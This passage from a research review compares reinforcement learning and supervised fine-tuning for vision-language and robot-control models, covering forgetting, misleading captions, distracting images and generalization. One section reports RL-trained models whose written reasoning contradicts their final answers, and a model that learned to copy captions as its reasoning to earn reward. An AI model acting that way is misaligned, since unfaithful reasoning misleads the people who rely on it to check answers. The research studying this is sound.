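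The ranking was the same for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and for MiniCPM-V-4, a model from another developer. It changed when Lu and colleagues trained all the weights of the 3B model instead of using LoRA. GRPO then scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 45.0% for SFT on medium examples and 35.0% for ordinary SFT. Filtering still closed much of the gap between SFT and GRPO, but not all.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, reached a similar explanation by studying forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual question-answering tasks, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge, SFT lowered accuracy from 52.1%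 to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

In the paper's own test of the filter, questions that the current model failed on every try were removed before GRPO training on each task, which left roughly half the data. With the filter, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points and average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.5%. If GRPO were already ignoring these questions, removing them should have changed little. Some of them probably became answerable as training went on.

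Reward design also matters. Lai and colleagues' reward was 0.9 for accuracy plus 0.1 for correct format. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong but two have the right format. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so the model trains on format as strongly as it would have trained on correctness. GRPO skips a hard question entirely only if all its answers receive the same reward.

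### Staying close to the starting model

A question often has several correct answers. Suppose a model shown a picture of a dog answers "dog" with probability 0.45, "puppy" with probability 0.15, and something wrong with probability 0.40. Both correct answers earn the reward. If we discard the wrong answers and rescale the rest, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. This is the smallest change that makes the model always right, with a KL divergence of 0.51 from the original probabilities. If an SFT dataset always supplies "puppy", a model that fits it perfectly has a divergence of 1.90, though it is no more accurate.

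Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL tends towards the smallest change. They proved that under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the solution of

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in P^* \ \text{and}\ \pi\in\Pi$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ the set of models that are always correct, and $\Pi$ the set of models that training can reach. No explicit KL penalty is needed, because RL reweights answers that the model already gives. The proof requires $\Pi$ to be convex, which is not generally true of neural networks, so the case for real models rests on experiments.

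Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used many different settings for both SFT and RL, so that they could compare models with equal scores on the new task. RL preserved earlier abilities much better. The best predictor of forgetting was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{new\ task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

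which measures how far the model's answers to the new task's prompts have moved. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images of digits. In the digit experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. The theorem concerns the divergence in the opposite direction, but that version predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.

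Two further tests help identify the cause. In the digit experiment, a network had to tell even from odd digits, and any even digit was an acceptable answer for an even image. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. On the science questions, they compared methods that trained on the model's own answers with methods that used a fixed dataset, and varied whether the model also learned from wrong answers. Methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, with or without wrong answers, while those that used a fixed dataset caused more.

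*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically how SFT on correct answers can make a model worse at other tasks. In the paper's simplified classifier, SFT also learns arbitrary preferences among equally correct answers, such as "puppy" over "dog". Learning these preferences can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on those other tasks. Idealised RL avoids this because its reward doesn't favour one correct answer over another.

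Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on VLMs in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL to solve jigsaw puzzles by putting nine shuffled pieces of a photograph in order. They compared GRPO with SFT on three kinds of data: answers without reasoning, reasoning written by GPT-4o, and correct reasoning sampled from the GRPO-trained model. The table gives results for the 7B model, in per cent. The last four columns cover abilities the model had before training: locating objects, reading documents, avoiding hallucinated objects, and answering university-level questions.

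| Training | Puzzles | RefCOCO | DocVQA | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 86.0 | 50.0 |
| SFT on bare answers | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT on the GRPO model's reasoning | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 48.8 |

All four methods taught the model the task, but they differed greatly in how much it forgot. Training on the GRPO model's reasoning prevented most of the forgetting that SFT otherwise caused, even though the loss function was the same. This reasoning was also more predictable to the starting model than GPT-4o's. Some of the forgetting after SFT on answers without reasoning was a change in format, because the model often answered RefCOCO questions with a list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of a labelled box.

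This experiment also helps separate the effect of difficulty from that of closeness to the model's own wording. The starting model solved none of the puzzles, so nearly all of them were hard by Lu and colleagues' definition. The model could still learn from them through GRPO because Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for each piece in the right place. In another run, they took the model's reasoning from an early stage of GRPO, when it solved fewer than 5% of puzzles, and paired it with the correct answers. SFT on these examples also taught the task with little forgetting. Hard examples therefore need not cause much forgetting if their wording is close to the model's own.

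SFT on the GRPO model's reasoning still lowered the RefCOCO score by 8.6 points, compared with 0.6 for GRPO itself. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO. Lai and colleagues did the same, so both papers may overstate how much of the difference comes from the choice between SFT and RL. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the settings of both methods, so their comparison is less open to this objection.

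The explicit KL penalty seems to matter less than the source of the answers. When Lai and colleagues removed the penalty, average accuracy on the seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 59.5%. But training became unstable, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The resulting model also scored 74.2% on POPE when it reasoned before answering, down from 86.6% for the starting model.

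### When RL also forgets

A model can stay close to its starting point on a new task and still drift from it on old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that forgetting depends on how much the answers to old prompts change. The KL penalty in GRPO measures change on new prompts instead, which is a good substitute only if the two kinds of prompt are similar. They trained VLMs in turn on five varied tasks released in 2025, chosen because the models were unlikely to have seen them in pre-training. RL caused severe forgetting, and the KL penalty slowed learning of the new tasks without preventing the forgetting.

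Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Implicit*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on eight tasks, from satellite images to operating a graphical interface. Average forgetting was 10.5 points for SFT, 6.0 for GRPO and 12.7 for ReMax, an RL method that compares each sampled answer with the model's single most likely one. Like GRPO, ReMax trains the model on its own answers, so doing that is evidently not always enough to protect it from forgetting.

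The same experiment shows why forgetting is an incomplete measure. Just after training on each task, the SFT model's accuracy averaged 70.7% and the GRPO model's 60.4%. At the end of the sequence, the averages were 60.1% and 54.7%. The SFT model forgot more but still finished with higher accuracy because it had learned more initially.

### Changes to the image encoder

RL might also make the model see better. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, trained whole VLMs, then detached the image encoders and tested them separately. Most of their experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected:

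$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^c$ is the preferred answer, $y^r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Song and colleagues class DPO as RL, but it trains on answers from a fixed dataset, as SFT does, so learning from the model's own answers can't explain any advantage DPO may have over SFT.

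In one comparison with 20,000 training examples, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on questions about text and charts, while the two were nearly equal on questions that depend more on knowledge. A linear classifier on the detached encoder's output was up to two points more accurate on ImageNet after DPO than after SFT. Song and colleagues suggest that contrasting two answers directs learning to the relevant part of the image. If one answer calls the curtains white and the other calls them floral, the difference between the answers depends on the curtains. In their examples, DPO's gradients were more concentrated on such regions.

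In another comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was trained with either GRPO or SFT for 1,500 steps. The GRPO model's encoder scored 53.9% on ImageNet, while the SFT model's scored 52.0%. The GRPO encoder was also 1.8 points better at segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to an object or surface. These figures alone don't show whether GRPO improved the encoder or SFT made it worse.

Another experiment suggests that both kinds of training can improve a vision encoder. Song and colleagues trained a SigLIP 2 encoder as part of a VLM, then froze it and connected it to a new language model. The average score on visual questions was 52.4% with the original encoder, 54.6% after training that ended with SFT, and 55.6% after training that ended with DPO. Most of the improvement came from training the encoder with a language model, rather than from using DPO instead of SFT. As Song and colleagues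 acknowledge, DPO also had more information, because the SFT data didn't include the rejected answers.

A better encoder can add to RL's advantage but can't be the whole explanation, because RL also forgets less than SFT in language models that have no image encoder. In VLMs, Yao and colleagues found that RL with their fuller reward improved results on unfamiliar kinds of image even with the encoder frozen. Song and colleagues' tests mostly measure general visual ability, so they don't show how much the encoder contributes under distribution shift.

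### Exploring different answers

RL samples many answers to each question and may find methods that a dataset with one answer per question lacks. In their text-only experiments, Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in solutions to math problems, and identified 138. A few methods were common, but most were rare. Datasets with more solutions per problem covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often on other kinds of reasoning tasks and solved more questions with them.

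Hou and colleagues found that SFT benefited from incorrect solutions as well as correct ones. They first trained on 39,000 correct solutions, the same number used in RL. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers improved general reasoning further, perhaps because many of them contained useful steps.

In VLMs, Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, tested whether making GRPO's answers more varied improves OOD performance. Their method adds random noise to the language model's final internal vector $h$, which has $d$ components, before half of the answers in each group:

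$$\tilde h = h + \sigma\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt d}\,\epsilon$$

Each component of $\epsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution, so $\sigma = 0.2$ produces noise about a fifth as long as $h$. The noise directly affects only the first token of the answer, but this may change the tokens that follow. The noise fades to zero during training, and the image encoder stays frozen.

Jerge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and tested it on five other benchmarks. Over two random seeds, the out-of-distribution average was 51.9% for ordinary GRPO and 52.8% for GRPO with noise. The two seeds differed by no more than about 0.4 points for either method, so the gain is probably real, but it is small. On geometry, the two methods' ranges overlapped.

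The benefit also depended on the settings and the model. In a single run with $\sigma = 0.4$, the OOD average was 50.7%, below that of ordinary GRPO. Noise did not change a 3B model's average but raised that of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking by 1.3 points. Adding noise to the image instead gave a higher average, 56.2%, mostly because of a 15-point rise on one benchmark. Without that benchmark, the average was 54.1%, against 52.8% for ordinary GRPO.

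These runs compare only versions of RL, so they show only that more varied answers can help a little. Hou and colleagues provide more direct evidence about SFT, but their experiments don't include images.

### Does the reward itself matter?

The two losses are more alike than they look. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

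This is the SFT gradient on the model's own correct answers, resampled as the model changes. Training this way was one of the methods that caused little forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' science experiment. The reward may therefore mainly serve to select the answers the model learns from.

Lu and colleagues' filtered SFT supports this view. It used the ordinary SFT loss and beat GRPO under distribution shift, so good OOD performance does not require reward-based training, and the SFT loss does not by itself prevent it. The result doesn't prove that GRPO works through the same filter, because the best SFT run included easy examples, from which GRPO learns almost nothing. The filter also uses the same information as a reward, since it checks sampled answers against the correct ones, though only once.

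Other successful versions of SFT depend on RL more directly. Zhang and colleagues' best SFT data came from a model they had trained with GRPO, and much of Hou and colleagues' data also came from an RL-trained model. In those cases, SFT transfers what a model has already learned through RL.

Some of RL's apparent advantage may also come from comparing it with SFT that ran too long. Lin and Zhang found that models followed altered instructions early in SFT and then quickly lost this ability. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that RL after SFT recovers part of the lost OOD performance but generally doesn't exceed the best earlier SFT checkpoint.

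The explanations based on difficulty and closeness overlap. If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.05, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight tries, in which case Lu and colleagues' filter removes the example. At probability 0.5, the chance is 0.4%. The filter therefore tends to remove the answers that would require the largest change in the model. Exploration is compatible with both explanations, but it partly favors answers that require larger changes, because rare methods are less familiar to the model. Hou and colleagues' best large dataset balanced the two, taking 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger one.

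Closeness better explains what a model keeps than what it gains. In a visual reasoning experiment, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on solutions from a larger model and, separately, on its own correct solutions. It averaged 53.9% over six tests with the larger model's solutions and 53.2% with its own, about the same as the 53.1% with GRPO. Training only on the larger model's solutions to medium-difficulty problems raised the average to 55.3%.

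## Do reward-trained reasoning models withstand misleading text and distracting images?

The tests of RL described so far changed the pictures, the task or the rules. A misleading input keeps the evidence for the right answer and adds something that points to a wrong one. Most RL-trained VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them notice a contradiction or might give a false statement more chances to influence the answer.

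### False captions and false starts

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple tested five open reasoning models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. At least four of the five were trained with SFT as well as RL, so comparing them with Qwen2.5-VL-7B measures the effect of the whole training recipe, not of RL alone.

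Five of the eight benchmarks test counting and spatial relations, such as which of two objects is nearer, and the other three are broader. Even without misleading text, the five models were often no better than the model they were trained from. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Range of the five RL models | RL models above the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
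| 3DSRBench | 55.25 | 53.27 to 57.59 | 3 |
| CV-Bench | 78.60 | 72.68 to 82.29 | 1 |
| SpatialMM Objects | 69.99 | 68.70 to 72.24 | 3 |
| SpatialMM Multihop | 61.17 | 50.16 to 58.25 | 0 |
| WhatsUp | 96.89 | 94.43 to 97.44 | 1 |
| MMBench | 86.41 | 80.00 to 86.71 | 1 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 43.30 | 39.03 to 47.68 | 3 |
| V\*Bench | 78.53 | 54.45 to 80.63 | 1 |

The RL models beat the starting model in only 13 of the 40 comparisons. None matched the starting model on SpatialMM Multihop, whose questions need at least two steps of reasoning and so ought to suit a reasoning model. SpaceR and Video-R1 specialise in video, which may explain some of their losses on still images.

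Zhao and colleagues then changed the text in three ways that would not confuse a person looking at the picture. A false caption before the question states a wrong answer, such as "This is an image with five chairs". A false start puts a similar claim at the beginning of the model's reasoning, which the model then continues. The third change replaces the reasoning with a short filler sentence, so the model has to answer at once.

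Suppressing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy overall, raising it in 20 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark and lowering it in 18. ViGoRL-Spatial did better without reasoning on all eight benchmarks, while VLAA-Thinker lost 6.4 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite. But the models became less certain of their answers, so the written reasoning seems to have increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

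False captions and false starts did much more harm, and both reduced accuracy substantially. With a false start, several models' accuracy nearly collapsed on MME-RealWorld-Lite and V\*Bench. A test on RefCOCOg, in which the model draws a box around a described object, shows how much the models differ. If the object was on the left of the picture, the added sentence mentioned an object on the right. The score is the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

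| Model | Boxes scoring at least 0.5 with unaltered text | Average score lost with a false caption | Average score lost with a false start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting model) | 86.4% | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% | 22% |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% | 80% |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4% | 13% | 11% |
| Video-R1 | 49.7% | 52% | 19% |

VLAA-Thinker withstood the caption as well as the starting model, and the other three did worse. The added sentence did not necessarily contradict the picture, since there may well have been some object on the other side. Further training does not always increase this weakness. With a false caption, InternVL3-8B lost 20%, while SenseNova-SI, a version of it fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, lost 2%.

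Several checks indicate that the models respond to what the added text claims, not just to an unfamiliar prompt. The empty caption "This is an image." hardly changed accuracy, and a true caption raised it considerably. Adding a disclaimer such as "but I could be wrong" recovered some of the accuracy lost to a false caption but reduced the benefit of a true one. Offering "I'm not sure" as an answer did not help, and average accuracy tended to fall slightly. The models seem to treat a caption as evidence without being able to tell whether it is true.

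### Reasoning and answers that disagree

A model can also reach the right answer after reasoning that supports a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues call a response faithful if its final answer matches the conclusion of its written reasoning. This definition doesn't address whether the reasoning is correct or whether it reflects how the model actually arrived at the answer. The language model Qwen3-32B judged the responses. On 600 examples, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 91.8% of the time and was slightly stricter than they were.

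The models that best withstood misleading text were also the ones whose reasoning and answers disagreed most often. In one example, SpaceR was given opening text that falsely placed some yellow apples at the top of the picture. It repeated this claim throughout its reasoning but then correctly answered "bottom right". The model got the answer right by departing from its reasoning, but anyone who relied on that reasoning to check the answer would have been misled.

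Zhao and colleagues studied how such behaviour develops by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions. The reward depended on the final answer and the format. A second version added 2,100 geometry problems. A third also altered 40% of the spatial and counting questions by adding a true caption, a false caption, a true start or a false start, in equal proportions. The true statements were meant to keep the model from learning to reject every caption.

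Accuracy rose during training, and the geometry problems usually raised it further. Models trained without the altered examples still lost much of their accuracy when the caption was false. Including those examples in training brought accuracy under a false caption close to accuracy on unaltered questions. The examples helped less against false starts, perhaps because models tend strongly to continue reasoning that appears to be their own.

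Agreement between the models' reasoning and their answers generally fell, even on unaltered questions, and training on altered examples did not prevent this. The reward did not discourage the mismatch, because a correct answer earned full credit regardless of the reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues therefore tried rewarding a model only when its answer was correct and matched its reasoning. This restored agreement between the two, but the models came to rely too much on misleading text. Combining the new reward with the altered examples made training unstable. In one test, the picture showed carrot sticks and the caption called them celery sticks. The model trained with both changes copied the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". A model trained on altered examples alone wrote its own description of the picture and answered correctly.

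Copying a true caption earns the full reward, because the reasoning and the answer are then both correct and consistent. True and false captions were equally common in training, so copying works only half the time, but it is easier to learn than checking a caption against the picture. All these comparisons are tentative, because the random seed sometimes affected the results more than the choice of training data did.

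### Results for frontier models

Zhao and colleagues gave the same tests to four closed models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (both April 2025) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026). All four lost less accuracy than the open models, and their reasoning matched their answers more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. The comparison is not quite equal, because the researchers could not insert a false start directly and had to ask these models to continue from one. They also left out responses that contained no answer.

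Some errors came from how a model interpreted the task. In one case, the picture showed four bananas and the caption said there were none. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four, treated the caption as a premise of the puzzle, and answered zero.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) makes the conflict harder by using 499 pictures of strange scenes. Each question has an obvious answer that is wrong for the picture, and a sentence written by Gemini 3 Flash supports that wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent from tests in April and May 2026. In the last column, the model first describes the picture without seeing the false sentence. A second call then combines the description with the sentence, and is told to favour the description if it is confident.

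| Model | Picture and question only | With false text | With false text, reasoning step by step | Description first, then false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 48.1 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 65.1 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 39.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 55.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 55.5 | 68.0 |

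Five of the six models scored higher with false text than without it, probably because only the prompt with false text told them to trust the picture. The difference between the first two columns therefore doesn't measure the effect of the text alone. The low scores in the first column, where there was no false text, also show that many errors came from the models' own expectations.

GPT-5.1's score of 7.9% depends heavily on the wording of the false sentences. When Lai and Huang replaced these sentences with ones written by GPT-4o for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. Its success when it describes the picture first is better evidence that it can recognize what it fails to report. Its accuracy was 84.2% when the first call left out the false sentence and 63.7% when the call included it. For Kimi-K2.5, leaving the sentence out lowered accuracy.

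False text can also appear inside the image. *SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited the signs in 5,111 scenes and asked 20 models from seven providers to estimate where each photograph was taken. When a sign pointed to the wrong place, the median error rose from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. The average accuracy score was 47.1 out of 100 with the original signs, 37.7 with the text erased and 29.9 with conflicting text. More than half of the loss therefore came from removing the true text, which happens whenever a false sign replaces it. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern, with scores of 64.0, 50.2 and 44.4. The models gave coordinates directly, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

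### Distracting objects and labels

A picture can also mislead with details that are true and plausible but irrelevant to the question. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added such details to images in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, starting with 800 questions from MathVision, MathVista and MMMU. Human annotators designed 100 distractions as examples, and GPT-5.5 wrote instructions for more, which an image generator carried out. Experts then checked that the right answer had not changed and kept 506 items for the benchmark, Distract-Bench.

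The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first group consists of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and five reasoning models built from it.

| Model | Original picture | With distraction | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting model) | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
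| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

Three of the five reasoning models beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the original pictures, but only MMR1 still beat it when distractions were added, and its lead shrank from 3.4 points to 1.6. Some of these differences amount to fewer than ten questions, but in all six pairs the reasoning model's score fell more than its counterpart's. Ordinary corruptions of the same 506 pictures, such as blur and noise, produced no such pattern, so the reasoning models' larger drops don't come from a general weakness in perception.

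The distractions appeared in the written reasoning for 67.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking's wrong answers and 32.2% of its correct ones. For the Instruct version, the figures were 50.6% and 35.0%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models treat irrelevant details as evidence and reason from them. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because a model may describe more of the picture when it is already having trouble with the question. A direct test would suppress the reasoning on the same items.

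Written reasoning had no consistent effect in the other experiments. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, suppressing it helped about as often as it hurt. In Lai and Huang's tests, a prompt to reason step by step raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for the other three. Written reasoning may help when the model uses it to check the picture and hurt when the reasoning builds on the misleading detail.

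### Training on questions that contradict the picture

RL can also target this weakness directly. In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 20,000 questions that contradict their pictures, for example by asking for the colour of a ball when the picture has no ball. The right response is to point out the mistake. They compared three remedies: a prompt that tells the model to check the picture, SFT on 10,000 examples, and RL on 1,000. In RL, a language model gave a reward of +1 if the response meant the same as the reference answer and −1 otherwise.

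The table shows the percentage of responses that accepted the false assumption, according to a GPT-4o judge. The SFT and RL figures are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Before training | Prompt to check | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
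| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |

RL did best on every model, with a tenth as many training examples as SFT, but it was less stable. Its standard deviation across seeds was between 2 and 5 points for most models and 18 points for InstructBLIP, compared with less than 1 for SFT in most cases. Partway through training, InstructBLIP began to produce long, repetitive and irrelevant responses, so its lower error rate does not mean that its answers improved.

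The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so these gains are in-distribution. Because every question contained a false assumption, a model could have scored well by objecting to everything. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 probably didn't do this, since their scores on nine general benchmarks hardly changed. InstructBLIP lost about half its score on MMBench after SFT and three-quarters of its scores on two other benchmarks after RL.

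### Answers that do not depend on the picture

RL may make models easier to mislead if it teaches them to guess answers from the question alone. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ProSR* by replacing the images with blank ones. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on spatial questions, first with SFT on 22,000 reasoning examples and then with GRPO on 45,000 questions. Their own method, also called ProSR, adds two penalties to GRPO. The blank-image test used 480 questions from the same sources as the training data.

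| Training | Correct with a blank image | Same answer with and without the picture | Average on five spatial benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.9 | 38.5 | 60.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 53.5 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| SFT, then ProSR | 32.1 | 33.8 | 69.3 |

After GRPO, the model answered more than half of the questions correctly with blank images. Its accuracy on this test rose by almost 17 points, while its benchmark average rose by only 3. The reward for correct answers had apparently taught it which answers were likely for each kind of question.

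One of ProSR's penalties compares the model's reasoning with the real picture and with a blank one. It uses the model's uncertainty at successive points in the reasoning, rescaled so that the values add up to 1. If $z$ is this sequence for the real picture and $z^{\varnothing}$ the one for the blank image, their similarity and the penalty are

$$s = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - z^{\varnothing}\rVert_1, \qquad R_{\mathrm{cf}} = -\,\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{s-0.4}{0.6}\right)$$

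where the clip function limits the value to between 0 and 1. The penalty applies only if both attempts give the same answer. A similarity of 0.7, for example, gives a penalty of 0.5, which has a weight of 0.1 and so takes 0.05 off the reward. The second penalty applies when uncertainty rises again towards the end of the reasoning. Using only the first penalty reduced the share of unchanged answers from 57.9% to 43.8% and raised the benchmark average to 67.1%.

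ProSR's training included blank images and penalised unchanged answers, so the model may partly have learned to respond differently when the image is blank. The blank-image results alone therefore don't prove that it uses pictures better. The higher benchmark scores are stronger evidence, although they come from a single starting model. In a smaller experiment, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used GRPO to make Qwen3.5-4B rely less on the wording of questions. The gains were modest, and the test had only 100 examples.

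ProSR improved most over plain GRPO on the benchmarks closest to its training questions, which came partly from the MindCube and SPAR collections. It scored 12.8 points higher on MindCube-Tiny and 5.9 points higher on SPAR-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, it gained 3.6, 3.3 and 0.8 points.

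## Do the gains survive in models that control robots and cars?

The models described so far answer questions, and a wrong answer doesn't change the next question. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements. During SFT, it learns to imitate demonstrations.

OpenVLA, a widely used open model, represents these movements as tokens. It divides the range of each movement into 256 intervals and outputs the number of one interval, so SFT can use the same loss as for text. But each movement also changes the next image. If the arm drifts slightly to one side, the camera records a scene unlike those in the demonstrations. The next movement is then less reliable, and the arm may drift further.

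Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of a familiar situation and never recovers from one. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the limit is about 12.8 wrong steps, compared with 0.5 if each mistake affected only its own step. RL might reduce this problem because the model practises in situations that its own mistakes created.

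### New scenes, new instructions and new starting positions

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested this by training OpenVLA in a simulator to pick up objects and put them on a plate. They used 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner for SFT, because adding more didn't improve results further. They used PPO for RL, which worked better here than GRPO or DPO. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly.

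Training varied the table, the object and the positions. The 15 further tests fall into three groups. Vision tests use new tables or lay textures over the image. Semantics tests use new objects, new containers or reworded instructions, or add a second object or container. Execution tests change where the objects or the arm start, or move the object partway through. The results table shows the average of the published success rates, in per cent, and the share of its success in the training setting that each model kept.

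| Tests | SFT | RL | Share kept by SFT | Share kept by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 78.1 | 93.8 | | |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64.2 | 76.6 | 82 | 82 |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 54.0 | 72.8 | 69 | 78 |
| Execution (3 tests) | 39.8 | 78.3 | 51 | 83 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that RL helps greatly with execution, moderately with semantics, and about as much as SFT with vision. The vision finding is about the share of its training-setting success rate that each method kept. RL had the higher success rate in every vision test, but it also led by 15.7 points in the training setting.

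Across the 15 tests, SFT succeeded in 54.6% of attempts on average and RL in 75.1%, but RL's lead was three times as large in execution as in vision. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, SFT succeeded in 33.9% of attempts and RL in 79.7%. When the object moved partway through, the rates were 28.6% and 74.5%.

The RL model had learned to try again after a failed grasp, while the SFT model carried on as if the grasp had worked. The planner's demonstrations followed a narrow set of paths and probably contained no such recoveries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations from people might vary more, so SFT's weakness here may come partly from the data. The study also covers only one type of task, in simulation.

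The semantics tests differ in how much they require the model to use the instruction. With reworded instructions, RL succeeded in 89.1% of attempts, but the table held only one object and one plate, so the model could succeed without reading them. With two unfamiliar objects to choose between, RL succeeded in 57.8% of attempts and SFT in 29.7%.

RL's gains can also be mostly limited to the tasks used in training. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) applied RL in one simulator after SFT on many tasks. This raised success by only 0.4 points on an OOD version of the simulator's tasks, and from 25.7% to 26.6% on tasks with moving objects. RL did not hurt performance elsewhere.

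### Teaching a robot which visual changes matter

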